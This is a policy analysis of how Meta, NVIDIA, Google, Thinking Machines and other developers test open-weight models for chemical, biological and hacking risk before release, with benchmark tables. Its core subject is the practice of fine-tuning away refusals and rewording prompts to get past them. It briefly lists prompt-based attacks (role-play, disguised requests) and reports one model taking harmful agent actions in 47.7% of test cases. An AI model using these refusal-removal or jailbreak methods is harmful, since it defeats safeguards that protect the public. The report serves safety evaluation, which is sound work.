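Song and colleagues compared it with three existing open-weight models. They argued that publishing a model no more capable than these was unlikely to add much risk. The scores below are percentages.

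| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 63.6 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench, ten tries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
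| Errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

Code World Model didn't have the highest score on any of these tests. Song and colleagues write that it was consistently at or below the level of the other models in chemistry and biology, which is slightly too strong, since it beat two of them on BioLP-Bench. In another hacking test, none of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even with detailed hints. Meta rated Code World Model's risk as moderate and released it.

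The testers used the released version, with the system prompt that gave the best results. They gave the hacking agent only a command line and Python, and 15 minutes per attempt. They acknowledged that better tools might have raised its scores.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". This is a poor assumption for an open-weight release, because a novice can download a version that an expert has already modified. Code World Model is also fairly cheap to fine-tune, since it has only 32 billion parameters.

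The assumption doesn't fit the report's own threat scenarios either. One involves highly skilled actors producing high-impact biological weapons, and such a group could presumably find someone who can fine-tune a model. OpenAI had also published its gpt-oss study seven weeks earlier. Song and colleagues cite OpenAI's work as an example of fine-tuning, so they knew a developer could run such a test before release.

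Fine-tuning Code World Model to stop refusing would probably have had little effect on its biology scores, because it refused none of the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry and rarely refused in the biology tests overall. In the hacking tests, models sometimes described an attack in general terms instead of carrying it out. Song and colleagues thought safety training might be the cause, and wrote that malicious fine-tuning would make the evaluation more comprehensive.

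It's harder to say how much an attacker could have improved the model with further training. The model solved 25% of the Cybench challenges in ten tries, so training would have had to triple its score to reach the 75% threshold that Meta adopted in 2026. But in molecular biology it was only about six points behind Qwen3-Coder, so a modest gain could have put it ahead. Attackers can fine-tune Qwen3-Coder too, so a fair comparison would have required giving both models the same training.

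Song and colleagues said Meta intended to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations of open models. Meta committed to this in its second framework in April 2026, but only for models that count as Frontier AI.

### Muse Spark

Muse Spark, which powers the Meta AI assistant, was the first model in the new family. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model high-risk for chemistry and biology before safeguards, and moderate-risk or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control.

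Meta tested Muse Spark without external filters, a helpful-only version of it, and the complete Meta AI product. For chemistry and biology, it used the final model where possible and the helpful-only version where refusals would have distorted the results. Meta had not tested a helpful-only version of Code World Model, although anyone could remove that model's refusals. Muse Spark was a hosted model, and nobody outside Meta had its weights.

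Even the helpful-only version refused some of the most dangerous tasks, because Meta could not remove all of the safety data from its training. The testers changed the system prompt to get around these refusals and excluded any that remained from the scores, so refusals did not count as wrong answers. But if a model refuses the most dangerous requests most often, the score mainly reflects the milder ones. Further training for compliance might have removed the remaining refusals.

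These tasks came from a set that Meta developed with the company Faculty to cover steps where a real attacker would likely get stuck. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the available points on average. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model's answers reached that threshold. Meta did not name the open-weight model but described it as close to the best available.

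| Tasks | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Strongest open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats (15 tasks) | 67% | 53% |
| Biological threats (16 tasks) | 50% | 56% |
| Planning and carrying out an attack (13 tasks) | 92% | 92% |

Someone could therefore already download a model that did about as well as Muse Spark, though Muse Spark was ahead by two chemical tasks. Meta still rated Muse Spark high-risk because it couldn't rule out that an unprotected release would contribute substantially to an attack. If Meta had applied the reasoning it used for Code World Model, it might have rated Muse Spark moderate.

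The results are also a lower bound, as Meta acknowledges. The models had no internet access, documents or other tools, and Meta expected that having them would raise the scores significantly.

Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because users would not have the weights. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but the ratings therefore don't measure how dangerous the model would be if Meta released the weights. Meta also put off a full assessment of one biological outcome, the development of novel weapons by well-resourced groups, until a future deployment made it necessary. An open-weight release should surely count as such a deployment, since these groups could fine-tune the model and connect it to specialised biology software.

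Meta reduced the chemical and biological risk to moderate or lower with refusals, measures against persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' long-term behaviour. Meta AI refused 98% of the BioTIER questions, but Meta measured that rate with the product's safeguards in place, so it doesn't show how often the model alone would refuse. Meta promised additional reports if it later released different versions with distinct risks, which seems to include an open-weight version.

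### Muse Spark 1.1

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July 2026 and was also available to outside developers through an API. Meta kept the high rating for chemistry and biology before safeguards, and could no longer rule out a high rating in cybersecurity. It ran its capability tests in both areas on a helpful-only version of the model.

The model's hacking skill had improved considerably since April.

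| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, one try | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench, ten tries | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks on several machines | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Both models scored above 75% on Cybench in ten tries, so Meta had to run the harder tests on both. Muse Spark 1.1 did poorly on some of these. In ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, it solved 5 of 869 tasks in two hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216. Meta adopted the high rating anyway and called this conservative.

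Meta's analysis of the CyberGym attempts suggests that fine-tuning could bring out more of the model's ability. The model usually found the faulty part of the program but often failed to construct an input that would trigger the fault. It rarely used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, although it succeeded in 73% of the attempts with one and 57% of those without. Meta attributed the failures to inconsistent use of the available tools rather than a lack of ability.

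An attacker with the weights could try to train Muse Spark 1.1 to use its tools more consistently. The gain might be smaller than the figures suggest, because the model may have used the debugger mostly on tasks suited to debugging. OpenAI's training on hacking exercises also failed to fix gpt-oss's poor tool use. But only a fine-tuning experiment could show whether Muse Spark 1.1 would respond better, and Meta describes none in its evaluation setup, which reuses the Muse Spark method.

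Meta's refusal tests also help clarify what it means by the "typical adversarial attack portfolio" in its framework's BioTIER criterion. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's examples of such attacks all work through prompts: asking the model to play a character, adding misleading context, disguising the request, and reusing attacks developed on other models.

The protected system refused 96.8% of the questions under these attacks, far above the framework's 40% minimum. The portfolio suits an API but would be wrong for an open-weight model.

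### Muse Glimmer

Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced Meta's return to open weights on 10 August. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from Muse Spark. A compressed version runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker needs much less equipment to run it than to run the largest models.

Meta writes in the model card that Muse Glimmer isn't Frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's testing rules, including the promise of capability training before an open-weight release, therefore don't apply to it. Meta says it assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated the risk moderate or lower in all three areas. A copy of the model card appears on the page of Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models.

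It tested chemistry and biology directly and compared the results with those of other open-weight models. The last column below adds Muse Spark's scores from Meta's April report. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
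| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Muse Glimmer scored about the same as the two models of similar size and below the much larger Kimi K3 on every test. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to create materially new threats. Meta also repeated its Muse Spark tests of the main obstacles attackers face and again rated the risk moderate or lower, but the card doesn't include the scores.

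The comparison with Muse Spark matters for the exemption because a model counts as Frontier AI if it is likely to match one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Meta had found this of Muse Spark in chemistry and biology. Muse Glimmer trailed Muse Spark by about 13 points in molecular biology and virology, but by only 3.4 points on the human pathogens test and 1.9 on WMDP-Bio.

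OpenAI's specialist training raised gpt-oss's biology scores by 0.3 to 4.6 points. If training added 4.6 points to each of Muse Glimmer's scores, it would overtake Muse Spark on the human pathogens test but still trail it by about eight points in virology. This comparison is rough because OpenAI used different tests and a different model. It suggests that Meta's exemption was defensible, but that a fine-tuning test would have been a useful check.

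Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark's without separate tests for either, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. For cybersecurity, this inference is plausible for the model as released. But Meta rated Muse Spark as a hosted model, without fine-tuning, and cited its refusals and user monitoring as further protection. Muse Glimmer's users can train away its refusals, and Meta can't monitor how they use the model.

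The inference is weaker for loss of control, which depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. A smaller model isn't necessarily more honest or easier to control, and even closely related models can behave very differently. In a test of misbehaviour by AI agents, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases and Muse Spark 1.1 did so in 1.1%.

The card doesn't specify whether Meta used a helpful-only version in its chemistry and biology tests, and it doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning. For details of the method, Meta refers readers to the Muse Spark report, which left out fine-tuning because users had no access to the weights. That reason doesn't apply to Muse Glimmer, whose weights Meta published. If Meta left out this test, it didn't break its framework, because the exemption allowed it to publish the weights without one.

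For some ordinary safety tests, Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs. Meta recommends that developers add such protections to their own products, but an attacker won't add them.

### Muse Spark Open

On the day it released Muse Glimmer, Meta committed to publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a hosted model five days earlier. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that, at the same time, Meta announced a new independent board structure for overseeing model releases. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks".

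Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than two months later. The model is a much stronger test of Meta's framework than Muse Glimmer because it comes from the model line that Meta had rated high-risk. In the announcement, Meta mentions the additional safety training, states that the model met its release thresholds, and reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

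The announcement doesn't give a risk level before safeguards. The earlier ratings suggest it was high for chemistry and biology, and perhaps for cybersecurity, unless Meta removed some of the model's knowledge or changed its thresholds. Muse Spark 1.1 had those ratings in July, and Muse Spark Open builds on a later version. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, Muse Spark Open shares a base model with the newer Muse Spark 1.3. Neither post mentions filtering or unlearning dangerous material.

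Meta doesn't mention capability training in the announcement either, so readers can't tell whether Meta did it before the release. It should have if its newly named framework kept version 2's promise.

PyTorch says the additional training should make the model more robust against misuse "without system guardrails". This may partly make up for losing Meta's filters and monitoring, but users can still train the refusals away. On the day of release, the same team added support for Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a fine-tuning and reinforcement learning tool that attackers could use as well as ordinary developers.

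The model's size will deter some attackers. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta suggests running it on two high-end desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory. Fine-tuning a model generally takes more computing power than running it, but an attacker could rent the computers.

Muse Spark Open could have met Meta's thresholds in several ways, each of which would require different evidence.

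| Possible reason for release | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model was moderate-risk even without safeguards. | Scores after capability training, and an explanation of why the rating was lower than Muse Spark 1.1's |
| Safety training reduced a high risk to moderate. | Refusal rates after malicious fine-tuning, with the amount of training |
| The model added little to what other open-weight models could do. | A comparison in which all the models received the same training |
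| The newly named framework has looser thresholds. | The new thresholds and a list of changes |

Meta's emphasis on safety training suggests the second reason, which is the hardest to support. In version 2, Meta says it won't deploy a model with high chemical or biological risk without "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attacks. For open weights, those attacks should include further training. If Meta has found a way to make refusals survive further training, it would be an important technical advance, and outside researchers could test it on the published weights.

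People could download Muse Spark Open's weights before Meta published the full report, so any gap that outsiders found in it would come to light too late to affect those copies. Version 2 calls for a preparedness report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which may allow Meta to publish it shortly after the weights. Meta's *Scaling How We Build* had promised that the company's safety reports would show how it tested its models, where its evaluations fell short and how it closed the gaps.

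## What other developers of open-weight models promise and report

Many companies besides Meta and OpenAI publish model weights, and having a framework does not reliably indicate how a company tests its models. Thinking Machines has no complete framework, but before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, it trained away their refusals and tested the modified models for severe risks. NVIDIA and Google have frameworks, but neither makes fine-tuning part of the test for an open-weight release. The leading Chinese developers had published no frameworks of their own by December 2025.

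### Which frameworks promise elicitation

For its December 2025 survey, METR checked twelve published frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. It counted elicitation as present if a company said it intended to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon met this criterion. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

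This count is generous because it includes Google DeepMind, whose framework doesn't mention fine-tuning by testers. METR also compared only what the companies wrote, so a company without the promise may still test thoroughly. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since replaced their frameworks.

The twelve companies did not include Thinking Machines, Mistral AI, Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Xiaomi. NVIDIA matters most here of the five whose frameworks lacked elicitation, because it publishes large models and much of the data and code behind them.

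### NVIDIA and Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time. In the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026), NVIDIA calls the model its most capable yet.

In NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) wrote in August 2025 that the company had no frontier models in development. They define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, so a model that equals the best doesn't count. Meta's 2025 glossary had the same flaw, which Meta later fixed. Nemotron 3 Ultra almost certainly falls outside the definition, since NVIDIA claims only that it is about as accurate as other leading open models. NVIDIA (2026) nevertheless describes it as "frontier-scale" in the model card.

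The model may also fall outside the EU's stricter rules. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 6.6 × 10^24. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk applies above 10^25. Later training stages and generating any non-public training data also count towards the total, but they would have to add about half as much again to reach the threshold.

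NVIDIA's internal process could still apply in full. Simkin and colleagues describe a preliminary assessment that scores every model from MR1 to MR5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, with the highest score setting the model's level. For capabilities, a text generator scores MR2, a model with many distinct capabilities scores MR4, and one with many undefined capabilities scores MR5. Nemotron 3 Ultra could plausibly fit any of these descriptions, but NVIDIA promotes it for long-running autonomous work, which points to MR4 or MR5. The head of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment at MR4, and an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must do so at MR5.

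The detailed assessment scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are more lasting, more sudden, harder to detect or harder to predict. The result lies between 1 and 64. In an example from the framework, a model that could spread disinformation starts at 49, and its score falls to 5 once NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output. (The published values can't actually produce a 49. The nearest possible score is 48.)

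The framework doesn't break these scores down, but invented values show what happens to them when users download the weights.

| Situation (invented values) | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 | 2 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 48 |
| Hosted, with all three controls | 1 | 2 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 2 | 6.25 |
| Downloaded, user keeps the watermark | 4 | 2 + 1 | 0.5 + 2 | 30 |
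| Downloaded, user leaves it out | 4 | 2 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 48 |

Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model, but add that the remaining risk isn't always higher than for a complete AI system. They don't conclude that NVIDIA should score an open-weight release without the controls that users can switch off, and they don't give a score at which NVIDIA would withhold the weights. METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment in the framework.

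NVIDIA also forbids certain uses in its licences. Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and point to allegations that Chinese organisations used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

NVIDIA recognises the danger of fine-tuning. For frontier models, it plans to restrict unsafeguarded fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer, its own fine-tuning software, so that customers have fewer ways to train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less. This could help with a model that people can reach only through NVIDIA, but anyone who has the weights can use other software. NVIDIA's testers could do such training themselves to learn how much it would achieve, but the framework describes only tests that leave the weights unchanged, namely public benchmarks, human attempts to provoke harmful answers, and Garak, a program that tries known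 attack techniques.

With Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA published the base model, the finished model and a compressed version, along with training recipes and large parts of the training data. The base model predates NVIDIA's safety training. An attacker could follow the recipe without the safety examples to produce a helpful-only model. That would cost much more than training refusals out of the finished version, so few attackers would do it. But the release gives outside researchers an unusually good starting point for testing what the model can do without refusals.

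NVIDIA's model card reports benchmarks for agent tasks, reasoning, chat and long documents, but none for severe risk. The technical report has no separate section on safety evaluation either. NVIDIA may still have run such tests. The card refers readers to separate safety subcards, and the company may have a detailed internal risk assessment.

### Gemma 4 without its filters

Google's Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), Google writes that it ran all its safety tests "without safety filters" to measure the models' inherent capabilities and behaviour.

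Testing without filters was sensible because users needn't run any. But turning off the filters doesn't stop the model itself from refusing requests, so Google presumably tested the safety-trained model and not a helpful-only one. Google reports that models of every size produced "minimal policy violations" in response to text and images, were safer than Gemma 3, and seldom refused requests without good reason. These results describe how the models behave when users don't modify them. OpenAI's researchers had criticised developers of earlier open-weight models, including Gemma, for relying on this kind of measurement.

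On severe risks, Google states that it upholds the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. It cites the original 2024 announcement, although version 3.1 had come out three months before the report. Google doesn't give a rating for any of the framework's capability levels with this statement. It may not have needed to, because Google DeepMind allows itself a lighter check for models well behind its best, and Google's description of balancing "development speed with targeted safety testing" would fit that option.

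Google also says it shares Gemma models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". This is a little stricter than the open-release exception in the Frontier Safety Framework, which requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google doesn't explain in either document how it weighs them.

Meta has published biology scores for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which it used as a comparison for Muse Glimmer. The scores are some reason to want a fine-tuning test, because on two of the biology tests Gemma 4 was less than four points behind Muse Spark, which Meta rated high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards.

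| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 with 4.6 points added | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 50.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Work with human pathogens | 54.0% | 58.6% | 55.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 43.5% | 48.1% | 49.7% |

The middle column adds the largest gain that OpenAI got from specialist biology training on gpt-oss. With that gain, Gemma 4 would overtake Muse Spark on two of the three tests. Gemma 4 may well be below Google's threshold even after such training, because OpenAI used a different model and different tests, Google sets its own thresholds, and Meta based its rating of Muse Spark partly on other evidence. Given the model's size, Google could have checked this with little compute, and may have done so without publishing the result.

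### Inkling with its refusals removed

Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, on 15 July 2026. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The company released a second open-weight model two weeks later, described in its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Both models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

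Thinking Machines tested the models in three ways. It evaluated the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it. Four outside organisations received early access: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them.

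The company reports that the helpful-only versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easy it is to customise and use, would make dangerous skills more accessible.

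This is a good set of tests for a company without a full framework, and it includes helpful-only versions of the model, which matter for an open-weight release. But Thinking Machines gives no scores for these versions in the announcement or the model card. It also does not say how much fine-tuning it did, how often the models still refused afterwards, or which open-weight models it compared them with, so outsiders cannot check the main finding.

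It would help to know whether the comparison models still had their refusals. If they did, refusing would have lowered their scores and made Inkling look more capable by comparison, so "no new uplift" would be a stronger result than it sounds. If Thinking Machines removed refusals from all the models, the comparison was fair but left less margin for error.

The fine-tuning also taught the models only to comply. The company says in the model card that it wanted to estimate "latent capability", meaning what the model could already do. An attacker with biology papers or hacking exercises could also train a model to be more skilled. The test therefore doesn't show whether Inkling would remain comparable to its rivals after such training.

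FAR.AI's work could have covered part of this gap, but Thinking Machines says only that it gave FAR.AI early access to Inkling. It doesn't specify whether FAR.AI received a helpful-only version or permission to fine-tune the model. The outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk over existing open-weight models. Where they looked at safeguards, they found them not meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models, though this matters little if an attacker can remove the safeguards.

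People can use and fine-tune Inkling without owning the hardware to run it. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, which a home computer doesn't have. But other companies also host the model, and users can fine-tune it through Tinker, Thinking Machines' own training service. A hosting company can watch for abuse if it chooses to.

Tinker is also part of the company's plans for stronger models. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, from a hosted model for a limited group, to monitored access for everyone, to published weights. Before the last stage, users could fine-tune the model through a hosted service, which would let them change it almost as freely as their own copy while the company could still monitor them and close accounts. This would improve on the delayed release that the EU Code of Practice suggests, since ordinary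 use of a hosted model can't show what people might do by training it. But a serious attacker has good reason to wait for the weights.

Thinking Machines calls its proposal a high-level framework and "not a complete release standard". It hasn't decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should halt a release, but it plans to publish evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions in a more detailed version. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. At that point it will no longer be able to argue that people can already download an equally capable model, so it will need a capability threshold or some other rule.

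### Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI

The remaining developers fall into two groups, those with general frameworks and those with none in METR's survey.

| Developer | Framework in METR's survey | Elicitation promised | Other relevant material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Its lowest weapons rating includes models that do not respond |
| xAI | Yes | No | It tested a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast |
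| Mistral AI | No | – | It had a framework for moderating inputs in 2025 |
| Z.AI | No | – | It co-wrote guidance on open-weight releases in 2026 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | – | American rivals have published test scores for their models |
| Xiaomi | No | – | Those comparisons did not include its models |

Microsoft, which publishes the small Phi models, rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. One definition in the excerpts METR quotes is awkward to apply to open-weight models. A model is "low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives only public information, or if it "does not respond" to questions about such attacks. It is "high" if, for example, it meaningfully helps someone with a science degree develop and deliver a known weapon.

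Read literally, Microsoft's definition would rate a model low-risk if it had the knowledge to give that help but always refused. An hour of fine-tuning could then move the model from low to high without adding any knowledge, because the scale combines a model's knowledge with its tendency to refuse. Microsoft's promise to bring out a model's full capability should prevent this mistake if its testers remove refusals before they apply the scale. Microsoft should say explicitly that they will do this for any model whose weights it plans to publish.

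xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models. METR notes that its framework relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which has the advantage that outsiders can check the scores against a stated line. But the score also depends on the tested version, and METR found no commitment to elicitation. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company states that it ran every evaluation on a near-final release checkpoint, a version of the model saved shortly before training ended. xAI had trained the model to refuse requests that could help people develop weapons. For Grok 4 Fast, a hosted model, testing something close to the finished product made sense. If xAI later published the weights, it would need new tests with the refusals removed.

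As of July 2025, Mistral AI offered only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further capability testing, according to Özcan and colleagues. This is an odd emphasis for a company known for publishing weights, because moderating inputs protects a hosted service but does almost nothing for downloaded weights. Mistral has since signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires much more for any model with systemic risk.

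### The Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. In its model card for Inkling, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with several of these models and with three hosted American models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Adversarial requests (FORTRESS) | Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 (Z.AI) | 82.7 | 71.3 | 98.5 |
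| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 71.3 | 65.6 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.0 | 36.0 | 98.6 |
| Inkling | 63.8 | 78.0 | 98.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 56.4 | 77.6 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | 73.8 | 65.2 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | 84.6 | 96.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (hosted) | 89.5 | 82.4 | 98.5 |

On the command-line tasks, GLM 5.2 scored within two points of Claude Fable 5, one of the best hosted models of the summer. Skill at these tasks helps with hacking as well as ordinary programming, so a developer of a model this capable has good reason to test it for severe risks with the refusals removed.

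In the last two columns, higher scores apparently mean safer responses. All the models get nearly perfect scores on StrongREJECT. On FORTRESS, which uses more devious requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores less than half of what Inkling does. A developer that reported only StrongREJECT could make almost any of these models look safe. Neither test measures what the models could do after someone trained away their refusals.

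Capability test results for Chinese models are available partly because American developers needed comparisons for their own models. OpenAI published biology scores for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in its gpt-oss study, and Meta did the same for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6 when it released Muse Glimmer. These scores are useful but probably underestimate the worst case, because neither company had much reason to spend weeks bringing out the full ability of someone else's model.

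The Chinese developers may still have run severe-risk tests of their own and kept the results internal or given them to a regulator. But outsiders lack a published commitment to test a particular version, which would let them ask for the results and notice if a company had skipped a step.

Chinese organisations have written two frameworks that could fill the gap. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for developers in general. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model routinely. Between the lines it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and beyond the red line it should suspend development or deployment.

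An open-weight release is hard to reconcile with the middle category because a developer can't control deployment after publishing the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI in 2026, addresses this problem more directly. It recommends only staged or restricted access for models in the middle zone. It also calls for assessing fine-tuned variants, which makes it clearer about which version to test than the frameworks of NVIDIA, Google or Microsoft.

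But it is guidance, and Z.AI's part in writing it doesn't show which tests the company ran on GLM 5.2. If Z.AI adopted the guidance as its own policy and reported its test results for each release, it would have one of the strongest commitments of any open-weight developer.

Chinese regulation adds little on this point. The 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and give less attention to problems specific to advanced models, such as testing for unexpected behaviour. They also found no commonly adopted standard anywhere for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. As a result, they write, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

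### What developers disclose about elicitation

Even developers with detailed frameworks and long model reports often leave out how they tested. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) measured this in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* using STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all hosted models from spring 2025.

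For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the judgements and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they invited the companies to object.

STREAM asks three questions about elicitation:

- Which exact version of the model did the developer test?
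- Which safeguards were active, and how did the testers adapt to them?
- What techniques did the testers use to bring out the model's capabilities?

None of the reports fully described the elicitation procedure, stated concrete conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion about the model's capabilities, or included an example question. At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but individual tests did worse. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and ProtocolQA in the o3 report met 11 of 20.

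The sample is small and old, and includes no open-weight releases. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were relatively detailed for their time, and some other companies had published no report or too little to compare. Typical disclosure in 2025 was therefore probably worse than the results suggest.

One of their examples applies directly to developers who justify a release by comparing models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that used the easier single-answer format to compare a new open-weight model with an older one could miss a difference like this and conclude that the release added no risk.

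The choice of comparison can also mislead. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemistry and biology results only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model outscored them on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Google's statement that Gemma 4 is safer than earlier Gemma models has a similar limitation, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous if misused.

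STREAM's three questions would suit open-weight releases well, with a fourth added about whether the testers fine-tuned the model, for what purpose and for how long. Thinking Machines has said publicly that it removed Inkling's refusals, which answers the question about safeguards, but it hasn't described the training. It could do so in a paragraph listing the number of examples, the computing power used, and the refusal rate before and after. This wouldn't give attackers anything they couldn't easily work out themselves.

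## Whether risk should be measured against models already released

Thinking Machines released Inkling largely because people could already download models that were about as capable. OpenAI and Meta relied on similar comparisons when they published gpt-oss, Code World Model and Muse Glimmer. All three companies were judging marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one release, but if it is the only rule, it puts no limit on how dangerous open-weight models can become.

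### The case for comparing

If an attacker can already use an equally useful model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. It also keeps the new model from researchers, businesses and people defending computer networks. This argument is especially strong when the existing model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate. A developer can't say with any confidence whether its model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it can give two models the same questions and compare the answers.

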